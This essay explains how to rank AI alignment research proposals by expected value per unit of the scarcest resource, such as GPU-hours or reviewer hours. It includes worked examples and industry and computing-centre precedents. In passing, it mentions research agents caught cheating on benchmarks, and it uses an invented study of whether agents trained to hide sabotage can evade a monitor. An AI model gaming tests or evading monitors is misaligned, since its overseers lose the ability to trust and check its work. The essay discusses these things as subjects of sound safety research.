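# Ranking research proposals by value per unit of the scarcest resource

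## Why the scarcest resource belongs in the denominator

Research prioritisation means choosing which projects to carry out, and in what order, when an organisation has more good proposals than it can support. This choice has changed for organisations that work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and running code, have made some research inputs plentiful while others remain scarce. One way to choose is to estimate how much good each project would do and divide that by the amount it needs of the scarcest input.

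In a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described how the company ranks its research projects. Every one to two months, he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one and rank them. They tell the research staff of about 500 what the priorities are, and also signal them by how they allocate compute, meaning time on the company's processors. Chen said that people try "backroom deals" to get those processors, and that the hardest calls concern "a project that we just can't fund right now". He added that exploratory research takes more compute than training the finished models, so much of the list is presumably work whose payoff nobody knows in advance.

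Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called allocating compute the company's hardest problem. He stays out of those decisions as far as he can and lets Chen or Pachocki decide where research compute goes, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), which covers a Bloomberg podcast of 14 September 2026. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told the journalist Kantrowitz that OpenAI would not have enough compute even for its two highest-ranked applications, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its users.

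Chen describes a ranking but does not say that he and Pachocki divide a project's value by the compute it needs. His account fits a plain ordering by importance equally well. The two rankings can differ a great deal, as the arithmetic below shows.

### What has become cheap and what has not

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown a lot over that time. OpenAI published an update in November, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the average researcher was by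 then running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times the figure for May.

Much of this output still needs human work. The update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, reports that in October agents working on their own completed 46% of the tasks that would take a human two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures had at least doubled since March, but OpenAI warned, according to Infobae, that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Obvious failures take little time to deal with, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which appears finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. Some of OpenAI's researchers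 complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that somebody has to read closely before anyone scales it up.

A small experiment outside the company suggests the same thing. For AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team obtained the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers from their authors. The team gave frontier agents six days on each question, along with thousands of dollars in credits and compute. The agents wrote a paper on each question, and the original authors rejected both. Each run used less than half of its credit for model use, but it took the team over a hundred hours to read the logs and find out what had gone wrong.

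Those hours overstate the time an ordinary review takes, since the team was studying the agents as well as the papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were reading. The agents' automated self-reviews also raised many of the objections that the experts later raised, so software can evidently do part of the checking. But the agents responded by adding caveats to weak results when they should have changed direction. Two papers are a very small sample, but in both cases the scarce resource was someone who could tell a promising direction from a dead end.

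OpenAI can hire such people or move them from other work, and it has. By its count, its safety and alignment researchers logged 77% more workweeks in September than in January. That is fast growth for a human workforce, but slow compared with the elevenfold rise in agent time over about five months. The count also covers all documented research effort, and a new hire may need a senior colleague's attention for some time before providing any to others.

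### Constraints, units and scores

An input is a *binding constraint* if a little more of it would let the organisation produce more value. An input is *slack* if some of it remains after the organisation has chosen the best set of projects, so that more of it would add nothing. The usual sign of a binding constraint is that work is delayed for lack of it while other inputs go unused.

OpenAI's records from August 2026 offer a rough test of whether processors are scarce. On 7 August the company placed new security restrictions on work with Astra, then its most advanced model. Over the following week, the processors allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning (training by reward) work it analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, and researchers told OpenAI they had found other uses for the compute. If the company had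 had processors to spare, most of those taken off Astra would have sat unused. This is better evidence than an executive's remark that compute is short, since a company that raises money to buy compute has reason to stress the shortage. It does not show how valuable the substitute work was.

The definition says "a little more" because having a resource at all can be worth far more than adding to it. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Those answers measure the value of having agents at all. A team could value its agents that highly and still gain nothing from one more, because the work it already has is waiting for compute or for someone to read it.

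For an alignment organisation, the scarcest resource is likely to be processors or senior judgement, and each needs a unit. A *GPU-hour* is one graphics processor of a stated type, reserved for one hour. The type matters because newer chips do more work in an hour. Reserved time counts even when the processor is idle, because no other team can use it. Reserving 64 processors for a 48-hour weekend therefore uses 3,072 GPU-hours, even if the job crashes partway through. A *reviewer hour* is one hour of a senior researcher's time spent choosing, steering or checking projects. Choosing is included because it takes substantial time. At twenty minutes a project, each reader would need 100 hours to go through a list of 300 once.

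The *value score* of a project is its estimated expected value, measured in the same unit for every proposal. The estimate allows for failure, so a project with a one-in-ten chance of producing 500 units of value, and otherwise nothing, scores 50. The *ratio score* is the value score divided by the amount of the binding resource that the project still needs. This excludes any amount already used, because the organisation cannot get it back. A project with a value score of 90 that needs 60 reviewer hours starts with a ratio score of 1.5. Once reviewers have put in 50 of those hours, the ratio score is 9, provided that the value estimate has not changed.

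### The exchange argument

In an invented example, reviewer hours are the binding constraint and projects are divisible, so a project given half its hours yields half its value. A large study has a value score of 90 and needs 60 reviewer hours, which gives it a ratio score of 1.5. A short audit has a value score of 40 and needs 5 hours, which gives it a ratio score of 8.

The organisation has 60 reviewer hours and starts by giving them all to the study, which yields 90 units of value. If it moves one hour to the audit, the study loses 1.5 units and the audit gains 8, so the total rises by 6.5. Each further hour moved adds the same amount until the audit has the five it needs. The study then yields 82.5 units from 55 hours and the audit yields its full 40, for a total of 122.5, which is 32.5 more than before from the same 60 hours.

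The same reasoning works for any numbers. Moving *d* hours from a project with ratio score *r* to one with ratio score *s* changes the total value by *d* × (*s* − *r*), so the total rises whenever *s* is larger than *r*. An allocation can therefore be improved if one project is receiving hours while another with a higher ratio score could use more. Repeating such exchanges until none remain gives the hours to projects in order of ratio score. Ties aside, at most one project, the last to receive any hours, then gets fewer than it could use. Many real projects yield little or nothing until they are complete, and choosing among whole projects needs a further step.

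A ranking by value alone would put the study first, since 90 is more than 40. Here that mistake loses about a quarter of the attainable total. The loss can be far larger when the queue holds many small projects. If there were twelve audits as good as this one, the 60 hours the study needs would be enough for all of them, and the organisation would get 480 instead of 90. Ranking by value alone is harmless when every proposal needs the same amount of the scarce resource, because dividing by a constant leaves the order unchanged, but research proposals seldom need equal amounts.

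Ranking by value per dollar is also misleading, though less obviously. In the same invented example, the study has few cash costs beyond its reviewers, while the audit has to buy an expensive set of test data.

| | Large study | Short audit |
|---|---|---|
| Value score | 90 | 40 |
| Reviewer hours needed | 60 | 5 |
| Cash needed | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Value per $1,000 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Value per reviewer hour | 1.5 | 8 |

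Suppose the organisation has $200,000 as well as its 60 reviewer hours. If it ranks proposals by value per dollar, the study comes first and uses every reviewer hour. The total value is 90, and $180,000 goes unspent because no reviewer is free to supervise more work. If it ranks them by value per reviewer hour, the audit comes first and the study takes the remaining 55 hours. Spending rises to about $58,000 and total value to 122.5. Ranking by value per dollar does worse because it saves money, which the organisation has plenty of, instead of reviewer hours.

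Dollars are the right denominator when money runs out first, or when it can buy any amount of the other inputs at a steady price. An organisation that can rent as many processors as it likes has no processor limit separate from its budget, so it should count the rent in each project's cash cost. An experienced alignment researcher's judgement is much harder to buy at short notice.

Economists who rank projects in other fields use the same rule. In *Ranking environmental projects 12* (Pannell Discussions), part of a series on choosing conservation projects, the economist David Pannell puts cash in the denominator because these programmes always have a limited amount of it. He says the same applies to any limited resource, so projects should be ranked by their benefits divided by the amount of that resource they need. He says he has seen a funding scheme that instead subtracted weighted costs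 from benefits, which he considers only slightly better than ignoring costs.

Subtraction, unlike division, requires choosing how much value to deduct per reviewer hour, and the ranking of the two invented projects depends on that choice. If each hour counts for half a unit of value, the study scores 60 and the audit 37.5, so the study still comes first. If each hour counts for a full unit, the audit leads by 35 to 30. The order flips at a weight of about 0.91, and there is no way to know the right weight before working out which projects would fill the available hours.

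### What the method takes for granted

The organisation has to know which resource limits it most. In the example, dividing by dollars when reviewer hours were short lost 32.5 units of value, which more careful value scores would not have recovered. The scarcest resource can also differ between organisations. A company with a large research staff may be short of processors, while a university group with donated compute may be short of people to read the results. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and adds that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. So two resources may limit an organisation at once, or the main limit may change from one quarter to the next.

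Value scores have to show how much better one project is than another, as well as which is better, because division treats a score of 90 as two and a quarter times as good as a score of 40. Many committees rate proposals out of ten, and a committee might well give the study a 9 and the audit a 4. If the study would really do 900 units of good against the audit's 40, its true ratio score is 15 and it belongs at the top, yet the ratings would place it second. Such scales compress large differences in value, so dividing by the scarcest resource then favours projects that use little of it.

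The value of one project also has to be independent of whether the organisation carries out another. If the audit tests a behaviour that the study will also examine, the audit's score of 40 holds only until someone does the study.

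## Measuring how much of the scarce resource a project will use

If a team halves its estimate of the hours its project needs, the project's ratio score doubles, just as it would if the team doubled its estimate of the project's value. The hours estimate therefore deserves as much care as the value score. It is also easier to check, because computing clusters and calendars record how the hours were spent.

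### Expected remaining use

The number to divide by is the project's *expected remaining use*, which is the total amount of the binding resource it will use from today until it ends, averaged over the ways it might turn out.

The count excludes hours already used, because they can't be recovered. Cooper and Sommer (2023), in *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development*, apply the same rule to commercial projects. Their productivity index divides a project's value by the person-days or dollars it still needs. They use past events only as evidence about the future. For example, a team that has always been late will probably be late again.

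That evidence can change a score a lot. In the invented example, the large study's ratio score of 9 after 50 reviewer hours is right only if ten more hours would finish it. If the study is only half finished after 50 hours, the best guess is that it needs another 50, which lowers its ratio score to 1.8. Somebody has to estimate the remaining work afresh, because subtracting the hours used from the original request works only if the request was accurate.

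Use per week is a poor substitute for total use. A monitoring project that takes 200 GPU-hours a week for a year uses 10,400 in total, while a training project that takes 1,500 a week for four weeks uses 6,000. The training project uses 7.5 times as much per week but leaves more GPU time for everyone else. The weekly rate matters for scheduling, because the cluster can only run so much at once.

Many projects also have an uncertain length. Suppose a pilot needs 2,000 GPU-hours and has a 30% chance of leading to a follow-up that needs 40,000. Its expected use is 2,000 + 0.3 × 40,000 = 14,000 GPU-hours. Listing only the pilot understates this by a factor of seven, and listing both stages in full overstates it by a factor of three.

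The value score has to cover the same stages. Suppose that all the value comes from the follow-up and that the value score, which allows for the 70% chance of no follow-up, is 280. The ratio score is then 20 per 1,000 GPU-hours. If the pilot succeeds, its 2,000 GPU-hours no longer count because they have already been used, and the follow-up needs another 40,000. The value score rises to about 933, so the ratio score rises to about 23. If the pilot fails, the project should stop.

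Expected use is 14,000 only if the organisation stops after every failed pilot. If it goes ahead with the follow-up after half of them, the chance of a follow-up is 65% and expected use rises to 28,000. The extra work adds no value, so the ratio score halves. The organisation's record of ending projects is a better guide to whether it will stop than the proposer's plan, though later rules for stopping may improve that record.

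The figure of 14,000 GPU-hours is an average, and no single project of this kind uses that amount. Ten independent projects would use 140,000 GPU-hours on average, but there is about a 35% chance that four or more pilots succeed, in which case the organisation would need at least 180,000. The average is the right figure for ranking, but whoever books the processors also needs to know the range.

### GPU-hours

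A proposal usually lists the training runs the team hopes to complete. In a hypothetical case, a team plans ten runs, each on 8 processors for 50 hours, and asks for 4,000 GPU-hours. In the organisation's logs, one run in five crashed, on average halfway through, so ten finished runs will take about 12.5 attempts. The team also keeps its processors for ten hours after each finished run while it decides what to do next. Its research agents run on two more of the organisation's processors for 500 hours.

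| Use | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that finish | 10 × 8 × 50 | 4,000 |
| Runs that crash | 2.5 × 8 × 25 | 500 |
| Processors held between runs | 10 × 8 × 10 | 800 |
| Agents | 2 × 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 6,300 |

The project needs over half as much again as the team requested, although every run in the proposal was the right size.

Idle time counts toward a project's use of a resource if the project prevents others from using that time. King's College London's *HPC and sustainability* (2026), a report on the university's computing cluster, distinguishes between time left over when a job ends early and processors that sit idle while a job is running. The cluster releases the leftover time immediately, so other jobs can use it. The idle processors count in full, like any other reserved time.

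About three quarters of the jobs on the King's cluster completed successfully, but the share of processor time spent on failed jobs may not be a quarter. A job with a typing error may crash in its first minute, while one that runs out of time has used all the time requested for it. An organisation needs to know the share of its GPU-hours that went to failed runs, preferably by type of work.

Hours on different chips need a common unit. In *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*, White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024) describe how a US programme that shares out academic computing converts them. One credit is an hour on one processor of a particular machine, and each computing centre sets an exchange rate between credits and time on its own equipment. Centres can vary their rates to manage demand, but White and colleagues used the fixed base rates to compare usage across machines.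 An alignment organisation could set its own rates by timing a typical job on each chip. If the job takes 10 hours on the new type and 25 on the old, an hour on the new type counts as 2.5 hours on the old. Conversion makes sense only where projects can use either type. If the new chips are full and the old ones half empty, only hours on the new chips belong in the denominator.

The hardest item to forecast is inference, the computation a trained model does each time it produces output. Agents that run on the organisation's own processors use the same computing capacity as its experiments. If the organisation buys the agents' output from an outside supplier, it spends money instead, and that expense belongs in the budget.

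*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton-led experiment on two unpublished papers, shows how widely resource use can vary. On one of the two questions, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 40% of its $3,000 model budget over six days. When the researchers repeated the question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, roughly seven times as fast. Experts had set the budgets, so a proposer's guess is unlikely to be more accurate.

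Last year's rate of use may not help much either. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company where monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Output per developer meanwhile rose about 1.7-fold, so spending per unit of output rose more than tenfold. Forecasts of agent use need frequent updating, perhaps every month, even when forecasts for training runs can wait for the next planning round.

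### Reviewer hours

A project uses senior people's time before anyone approves it, while it runs, when its results come in, and each time revised results come back.

Reviewers have already read a proposal by the time they rank it, so the reading time should not count toward the hours the project will use. It does reduce the hours available for projects. If the organisation's reviewers have 400 hours in a quarter and spend 100 of them reading proposals, they have 300 left to allocate.

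The time spent steering a project is easy to underestimate because several people often do it at once. Cooper and Sommer recommend that a meeting to decide whether a major project continues should last no more than 60 minutes, and a quick interim review about 30. A 60-minute meeting with six senior people uses six reviewer hours.

The reviewer time needed for each accepted result depends on how often the work is good enough. If a submission takes 4 hours to check and reviewers accept 25% of submissions, they spend 16 hours checking four submissions for each one they accept. If agents let a team submit far more work but the acceptance rate falls to 10%, the time rises to 40 hours. If reviewers learn to spot a weak submission in one hour, the original 16 hours falls to 7, for three quick rejections and one full check.

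Estimators can easily count failures twice, once in the hours and once in the value. If a team will keep revising its work until reviewers accept it, the project needs 16 hours, and its value score should assume acceptance. If the team gets only one attempt, the project needs 4 hours, and its value score should include just a 25% chance of acceptance. The two ratio scores are the same. Entering 16 hours and also cutting the value to a quarter makes the ratio score a quarter of what it should be. Revised work may be quicker to check and more likely to pass than a first submission. If so, the organisation should record separate rates for first submissions and revisions.

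### What is known about the cost of checking

Few published figures can replace the invented 4 hours and 25%. The largest body of data comes from ordinary software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. He and his colleagues tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (code changes submitted for approval) there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the order. In their main estimate, AI accounts for a rise of about 1.5-fold.

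The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval than comparable ones.

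These counts and waiting times don't measure reviewer hours. A pull request can stay open for two days and get ten minutes of attention. The doubled load may have added few hours, because most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. That seems to be a limit on how much careful review each person does, and the company got more of it mainly by having more people review. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but this measure would miss slower damage.

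Public AI code shows a weaker version of the pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that humans typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may reflect who submits AI-written code more than how reviewers treat it.

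Kirgis and colleagues studied something closer to research review. Experts gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident or certain in those judgements. Grading in such depth takes an expert days, far more than 4 hours, which is why the team could study only two papers. These experts had also already spent months on the same questions. Poor writing made the papers harder to grade. Viet Nguyen, one of the experts, found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important".

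Two failures are too few to estimate an acceptance rate, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. With no acceptances, the amount of the scarce resource used per accepted result is undefined. The experiment also doesn't show how much expert time software could save by rejecting weak papers first. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but both final papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

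When a test can show whether a result is good, people may need to check very little. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents search for training methods that reduce ten defined failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents produced 1,601 methods. Training a small model with each one took about 30 minutes on one H200, a type of data-centre GPU, or about 800 GPU-hours in all. Benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring) showed which methods worked, and AI monitors found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. If one person had spent 4 hours checking each method, the work would have taken about 6,400 hours, more than three years full-time.

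The agents' best methods also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced alignment researchers on all seven failures that the humans attempted, though the humans could not revise their proposals after a test. Chen and colleagues put the inference cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, against the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. This comparison covers the cost of producing methods but leaves out the hours people spent choosing and validating the benchmarks, writing the rules and reading the winning methods, which a ranking by reviewer hours has to include. Much of that work happens only once, so a second project that uses the same benchmarks may need little senior time. A project on a failure that nobody has learned to measure must first develop a way to measure it.

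Reviewers can spend the hours and still miss errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research can look compelling and still contain critical mistakes that both humans and agents miss, because many of its tasks are hard to supervise. Hasty approval makes this worse because it lowers the recorded hours, which raises the ratio score of similar projects in the next round. An organisation that ranks by reviewer hours should therefore recheck a sample of the results it has approved.

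Since none of these studies gives hours per accepted result for alignment research, an organisation has to measure its own. Reviewers can log their time by project and activity, including time on work they reject, with separate records for open-ended research and work that a benchmark can score. The early figures will be rough. If reviewers accept 5 of the first 20 submissions, the true acceptance rate could be from about 9% to 49%. At 4 hours a submission, each accepted result could take from 8 to 46 hours.

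### Padded and understated requests

Proposers have a reason to understate what they need when the organisation ranks proposals by ratio score. But if their estimate becomes a hard limit on use, they have a reason to overstate it, because running out is worse than having some left over.

Supercomputing centres have dealt with padded time requests for decades. Users state a maximum running time for each job, and the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to processors, terminates any job that reaches it. *SafeWall* (Xu, Papka and Lan, 2026) reports that users tend to request too much time so that their jobs are not cut off. The paper tests a way to correct these requests on several sets of job records, including those of Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. If a job runs for a third of its requested time, a ranking based on uncorrected requests would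 treat it as using three times as much time as it does.

If every team padded its estimate by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same, although the organisation would fund too few projects. Padding distorts the ranking when it differs between teams, and Xu and colleagues found that users' habits differ. Their system predicts how long a job will take and adds a safety margin based on the user's record. If the record is short, the system moves the margin towards the average for all users.

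Some padding is sensible because it keeps jobs from being cut off early. Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and Funk (2026) tested a similar correction on about 35 million jobs from two other supercomputers in *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems*. They could remove only about 20% to 26% of the gap between requested and actual time while cutting off fewer than 1% of jobs early.

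Whole projects can use much more or much less than forecast. The University of Utah's computing centre, CHPC, published allocated and used hours by research group for autumn 2021. Together, the groups used 7.19 million hours, less than 4% over their allocation of 6.94 million. But one group allocated 20,000 hours used none, another with the same allocation used about 1,600, and a group allocated 100,000 used more than 150,000. The total alone is therefore a poor measure of forecast accuracy, because overuse by some groups offsets underuse by others.

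If a project's logged use keeps falling well short of its requests, it may be padding them. Repeated extensions, often sought late in a project when refusal would be most painful, suggest that it understated its needs, though neither sign is proof. *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015) quotes a scientist who chose how many simulations to run by how long they took to manage, because that time came out of the time for analysis. Such a project may leave processor hours unused because its people have run out of time, which suggests that processors are not what limits it.

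The simplest remedy is to multiply each request by the team's past ratio of actual to requested use. If a team asked for 30,000 GPU-hours over its last three projects and used 45,000, the ratio is 1.5, and its new request for 6,000 should be ranked as 9,000. Projects that stopped because they hit a limit need separate treatment, since their logged ratio is exactly 1 even though they might have used much more. Once teams learn that the organisation adjusts their requests, they may change what they ask for, so the ratio should be based mainly on recent projects.

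Another remedy is to cap each project at the amount used to rank it and require a new application for more. At Argonne LCRC, another computing centre at the laboratory, a project leader who needs extra time has to justify the request to a team that meets every Tuesday. Any extra time still unused at the end of the quarter expires.

A cap alone does not remove the reward for understating, because what a project has already used can't be recovered and so shouldn't count when it asks for more. Suppose an organisation has 60 reviewer hours. An honest team's project has a value score of 120 and needs all 60, which gives it a ratio score of 2. A rival project with a value score of 90 also needs 60, but its team claims 30, so it gets a ratio score of 3 and goes first. After 30 hours it needs 30 more. Its ratio score really is 3 by then, so the organisation is right to let it finish, but ends up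 with 90 units of value instead of 120.

If the organisation deducts the extra 30 hours from the rival team's next allocation, the team gains little by understating the hours it needs. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* describes a milder penalty at a US computing centre, where projects that have used up their hours can still run jobs, but only in a separate overrun queue.

Taking back unused hours discourages padding, but a sharp threshold for doing so could encourage waste. NLR, a US national laboratory, describes its rules in *Resource Allocation Reductions*. A project that uses less than 70% of its planned hours loses between 20% and 80% of the plan to date. A project that planned 25,000 hours for its first quarter and used 9,000, or 36%, loses 13,750. Under NERSC's 2024 rule, which removes half of any shortfall, it would lose 8,000. At NLR, a project at 69% of that plan could run 500 hours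 of pointless jobs to reach 71% and avoid losing 5,000 hours. At NERSC, the same 500 hours would save only 250.

All these remedies need a fair baseline. The team with the 2,000-hour pilot honestly forecast 14,000 GPU-hours, but its project will use either 2,000 or 42,000. The logged ratio of actual to forecast hours will be about 0.14 or 3, so the team will seem to have either padded or understated its forecast. Proposers should therefore state the hours for each stage and the chance of reaching it separately. The organisation can then compare the pilot with its 2,000 hours and the follow-up with its 40,000, and check over several projects whether about 30% of the team's pilots lead to a follow-up.

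## Estimating what an alignment project is worth

No log records how much good a project did, so the value score depends on judgement. An organisation can still break that judgement into parts and have people check each part separately.

### What the result would change

Estimators should begin by naming the decision or safety method that the result could change. Nobody can value a project to "understand deception in language models" without knowing what someone would do differently afterwards. A project to "find out whether our monitor catches sabotage before we let it replace human checks" identifies a decision, so estimators can ask who will make it, when, and what that person would do without the research. *Ranking Environmental Projects* (Pannell, 2015) similarly argues that a conservation agency can rank projects but not places or issues, because feasibility and cost depend on what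 somebody plans to do.

Basic theory may be several steps away from informing any decision, but its proposer can still name a method it might make possible and estimate the chance that each step succeeds. A proposer who cannot name such a method may have a good idea, but has given the organisation no basis for scoring its value.

The next step is to compare the world with the project to the world without it. In one of Pannell's examples, an environmental asset is worth 57 today. In 25 years it will be worth 76 with the project and 37 without it. The project's benefit is 39, although the asset gains only 19 over today's value.

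A project can be valuable even if the outcome is worse than today's. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of sabotage attempts by AI agents today, but would catch only 50% in a year because the agents will be more capable. A project that raises that 50% to 70% adds 20 percentage points.

The same comparison lowers the value of work that somebody else would do anyway. Pannell's example is a project promoting a cheap water-saving technology that households would have adopted without it. In alignment research, another team may be close to the same result. If that team would publish four months later, the project is worth four months of earlier access. It may also have value as independent confirmation, which needs a separate estimate.

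### Why the factors multiply

For a project with one useful outcome, the value score is:

Value score = *B* × *p* × *u* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*L*

Here *B* is the benefit if the project succeeds and people act on the result, compared with the world without the project. *p* is the chance of success, and *u* is the chance that people act on a successful result. *r* is the yearly discount rate, and *L* is the number of years until the benefit arrives.

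This follows the top line of Pannell's benefit-cost formula, which has four terms:

- *V*(*P*₁) − *V*(*P*₀) is the value of the outcome with the project minus the value without it. Each *V* covers all future years.
- *A* is adoption, the extent to which people change their behaviour, as a share of what the project needs to reach its goal. For a river project, it might depend on how many gardeners use less fertiliser. For an alignment method, it might depend on how many developers use it.
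- 1 − *R* is the chance that the project does not fail. Pannell prefers to estimate technical, social or political, financial and management risks separately, because people may underestimate a single combined risk. Four independent risks of 20% leave only a 41% chance of success.
- Dividing by (1 + *r*)^*L* reduces the value of benefits that arrive later.

Multiplying by *A* assumes that half the adoption brings half the benefit. Pannell accepts this simplification because people seldom know the true relationship. The assumption may be a poor one for alignment methods that prevent catastrophes, since one developer that ignores the method could leave much of the danger in place. In that case, it is better to estimate the benefit directly at the expected level of adoption.

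Pannell discounts because money spent on a project has an interest cost, but alignment results lose value mainly because developers replace the models that researchers studied, or make decisions before the results arrive. A result that comes a week after an irreversible decision cannot inform that decision, however low the yearly discount rate. The estimate of *u* should therefore include the chance that the result arrives in time.

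Pannell recommends multiplying by a factor if the whole benefit would be zero when that factor is zero. A result that nobody will act on, for example, has no practical benefit, however important the question. Many organisations instead give each factor a weight and add them up. Suppose one proposal has the largest possible benefit (scored as 1), an 80% chance of success and no chance of use, while another scores 0.5 on all three. With equal weights, the first averages 0.6 and the second 0.5, so the proposal with no practical benefit ranks higher. Multiplying the factors gives 0 and 0.125, which reverses the ranking. Different weights could correct this pair, but no weights can make the total proportional to every factor. When Pannell experimented with adding, some of the resulting rankings were very inaccurate.

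Weighted scores are nevertheless popular in industry. Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt (1997), in *Portfolio Management in New Product Development*, studied how 35 leading companies choose among projects. One of the best models they found for scoring projects was at the US arm of Hoechst, a chemical company. Managers there rated each project from 1 to 10 on 19 characteristics, grouped the ratings into five factors, and took a weighted sum of the factors. Technical success was one of the five, so a project that could not work lost only part of its score. Such ratings can help a committee notice what it has overlooked, but their sum does not measure a project's value.

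Multiplication has a weakness too, because it compounds bias. If an enthusiastic estimator overestimates each of three factors by 20%, the value score will be 73% too high. Managers at the Royal Bank of Canada noticed that projects rated highly on one criterion tended to be rated highly on many others. One precaution is to have different people estimate different factors. For example, the people who would use a result can estimate the chance that they would act on it.

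### A decision tree for research

The simple formula has only one useful outcome, but research often has several. Cooper and colleagues describe a method that deals with projects in stages. English China Clay, a materials producer, used it to calculate a project's *expected commercial value* (ECV):

ECV = (NPV × SI × *P*cs − *C*) × *P*ts − *D*

The formula describes a decision tree. The company first spends *D* on development. With probability *P*ts the product works, and the company spends *C* to launch it. Otherwise the company stops, having lost only *D*. After a launch, the product succeeds commercially with probability *P*cs and brings in future earnings worth NPV (net present value, their value in today's money), which the company multiplies by SI, a score from 1 to 3 for strategic importance. If the product fails commercially, it earns nothing.

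Suppose a product costs $2 million to develop and $10 million to launch, and its strategic score is 1. It has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it has a 60% chance of selling and earning $40 million. A launch is therefore worth 0.6 × 40 − 10 = $14 million on average. The company launches only if the product works, so the project is worth 0.5 × 14 − 2 = $5 million. If the company deducted the full $12 million even when the product failed, the project would seem to be worth nothing.

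English China Clay divided ECV by a project's capital cost because capital was its scarce resource. An alignment organisation short of reviewer hours would instead divide by the reviewer hours a project needs, and would not also deduct those hours from the value score. An organisation that earns nothing from its results can replace both NPV and SI with a direct estimate of benefit.

The larger change is that a research tree needs separate branches for positive, negative and inconclusive results, each with its own benefit and chance of being used. A product that does not sell brings in nothing, but a clear negative result in research can stop people from relying on a method that does not work.

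The invented large study, with its value score of 90, is an example. An organisation uses a monitor, an AI model that reads the work of its research agents and flags signs of sabotage. It plans to let the monitor replace most human checks a year from now. The study would test whether agents trained to hide sabotage can get past the monitor.

The organisation measures benefits against a past result, finding and fixing a flaw in its agents' access permissions, which it values at 100 units. It judges that not relying on a faulty monitor would be worth 500 units. But there is a one-in-five chance that someone would find the fault in time without the study, so the benefit of the study finding it is 400 units. If the monitor passes, the organisation will do what it had already planned, and the benefit would be about 60 units, from other organisations adopting the monitor sooner.

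| Result | Chance | Chance of use | Benefit if used | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor fails | 30% | 80% | 400 | 96 |
| Monitor passes | 40% | 50% | 60 | 12 |
| No clear answer | 30% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 108 |

The benefits begin in a year, so at a discount rate of 20% the value score is 108 ÷ 1.2 = 90. If the estimators had counted only the case where the monitor passes, the value score would have been 10, and the ratio score would have been about 0.17 instead of 1.5.

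The negative result is worth more here because it would change the organisation's plan. If the plan were to keep human checks unless the study supported the monitor, a positive result would change the plan instead. Estimators should therefore ask the decision-maker what the default plan is before the study starts.

A low chance of success should lower a project's score, but a large enough benefit can make up for it. A project with a 2% chance of producing 10,000 units has an expected benefit of 200, while one with a 90% chance of producing 150 has 135. One executive complained to Cooper and colleagues that multiplying two uncertain probabilities always punishes the more adventurous projects. The example shows otherwise, but the complaint is fair if the organisation only rates benefits out of ten, because that scale can't represent such a large difference in benefit.

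### Finding a common unit

The figures of 400 and 60 are meaningful only if estimators use the same unit for every proposal. That unit could be money. Pannell points out that dollar values show whether a project's benefits exceed its costs, whereas scores can only rank projects. An organisation that has already fixed its reviewer hours may need only a ranking. A better monitor would also be hard to price, since nobody buys or sells most of what it protects.

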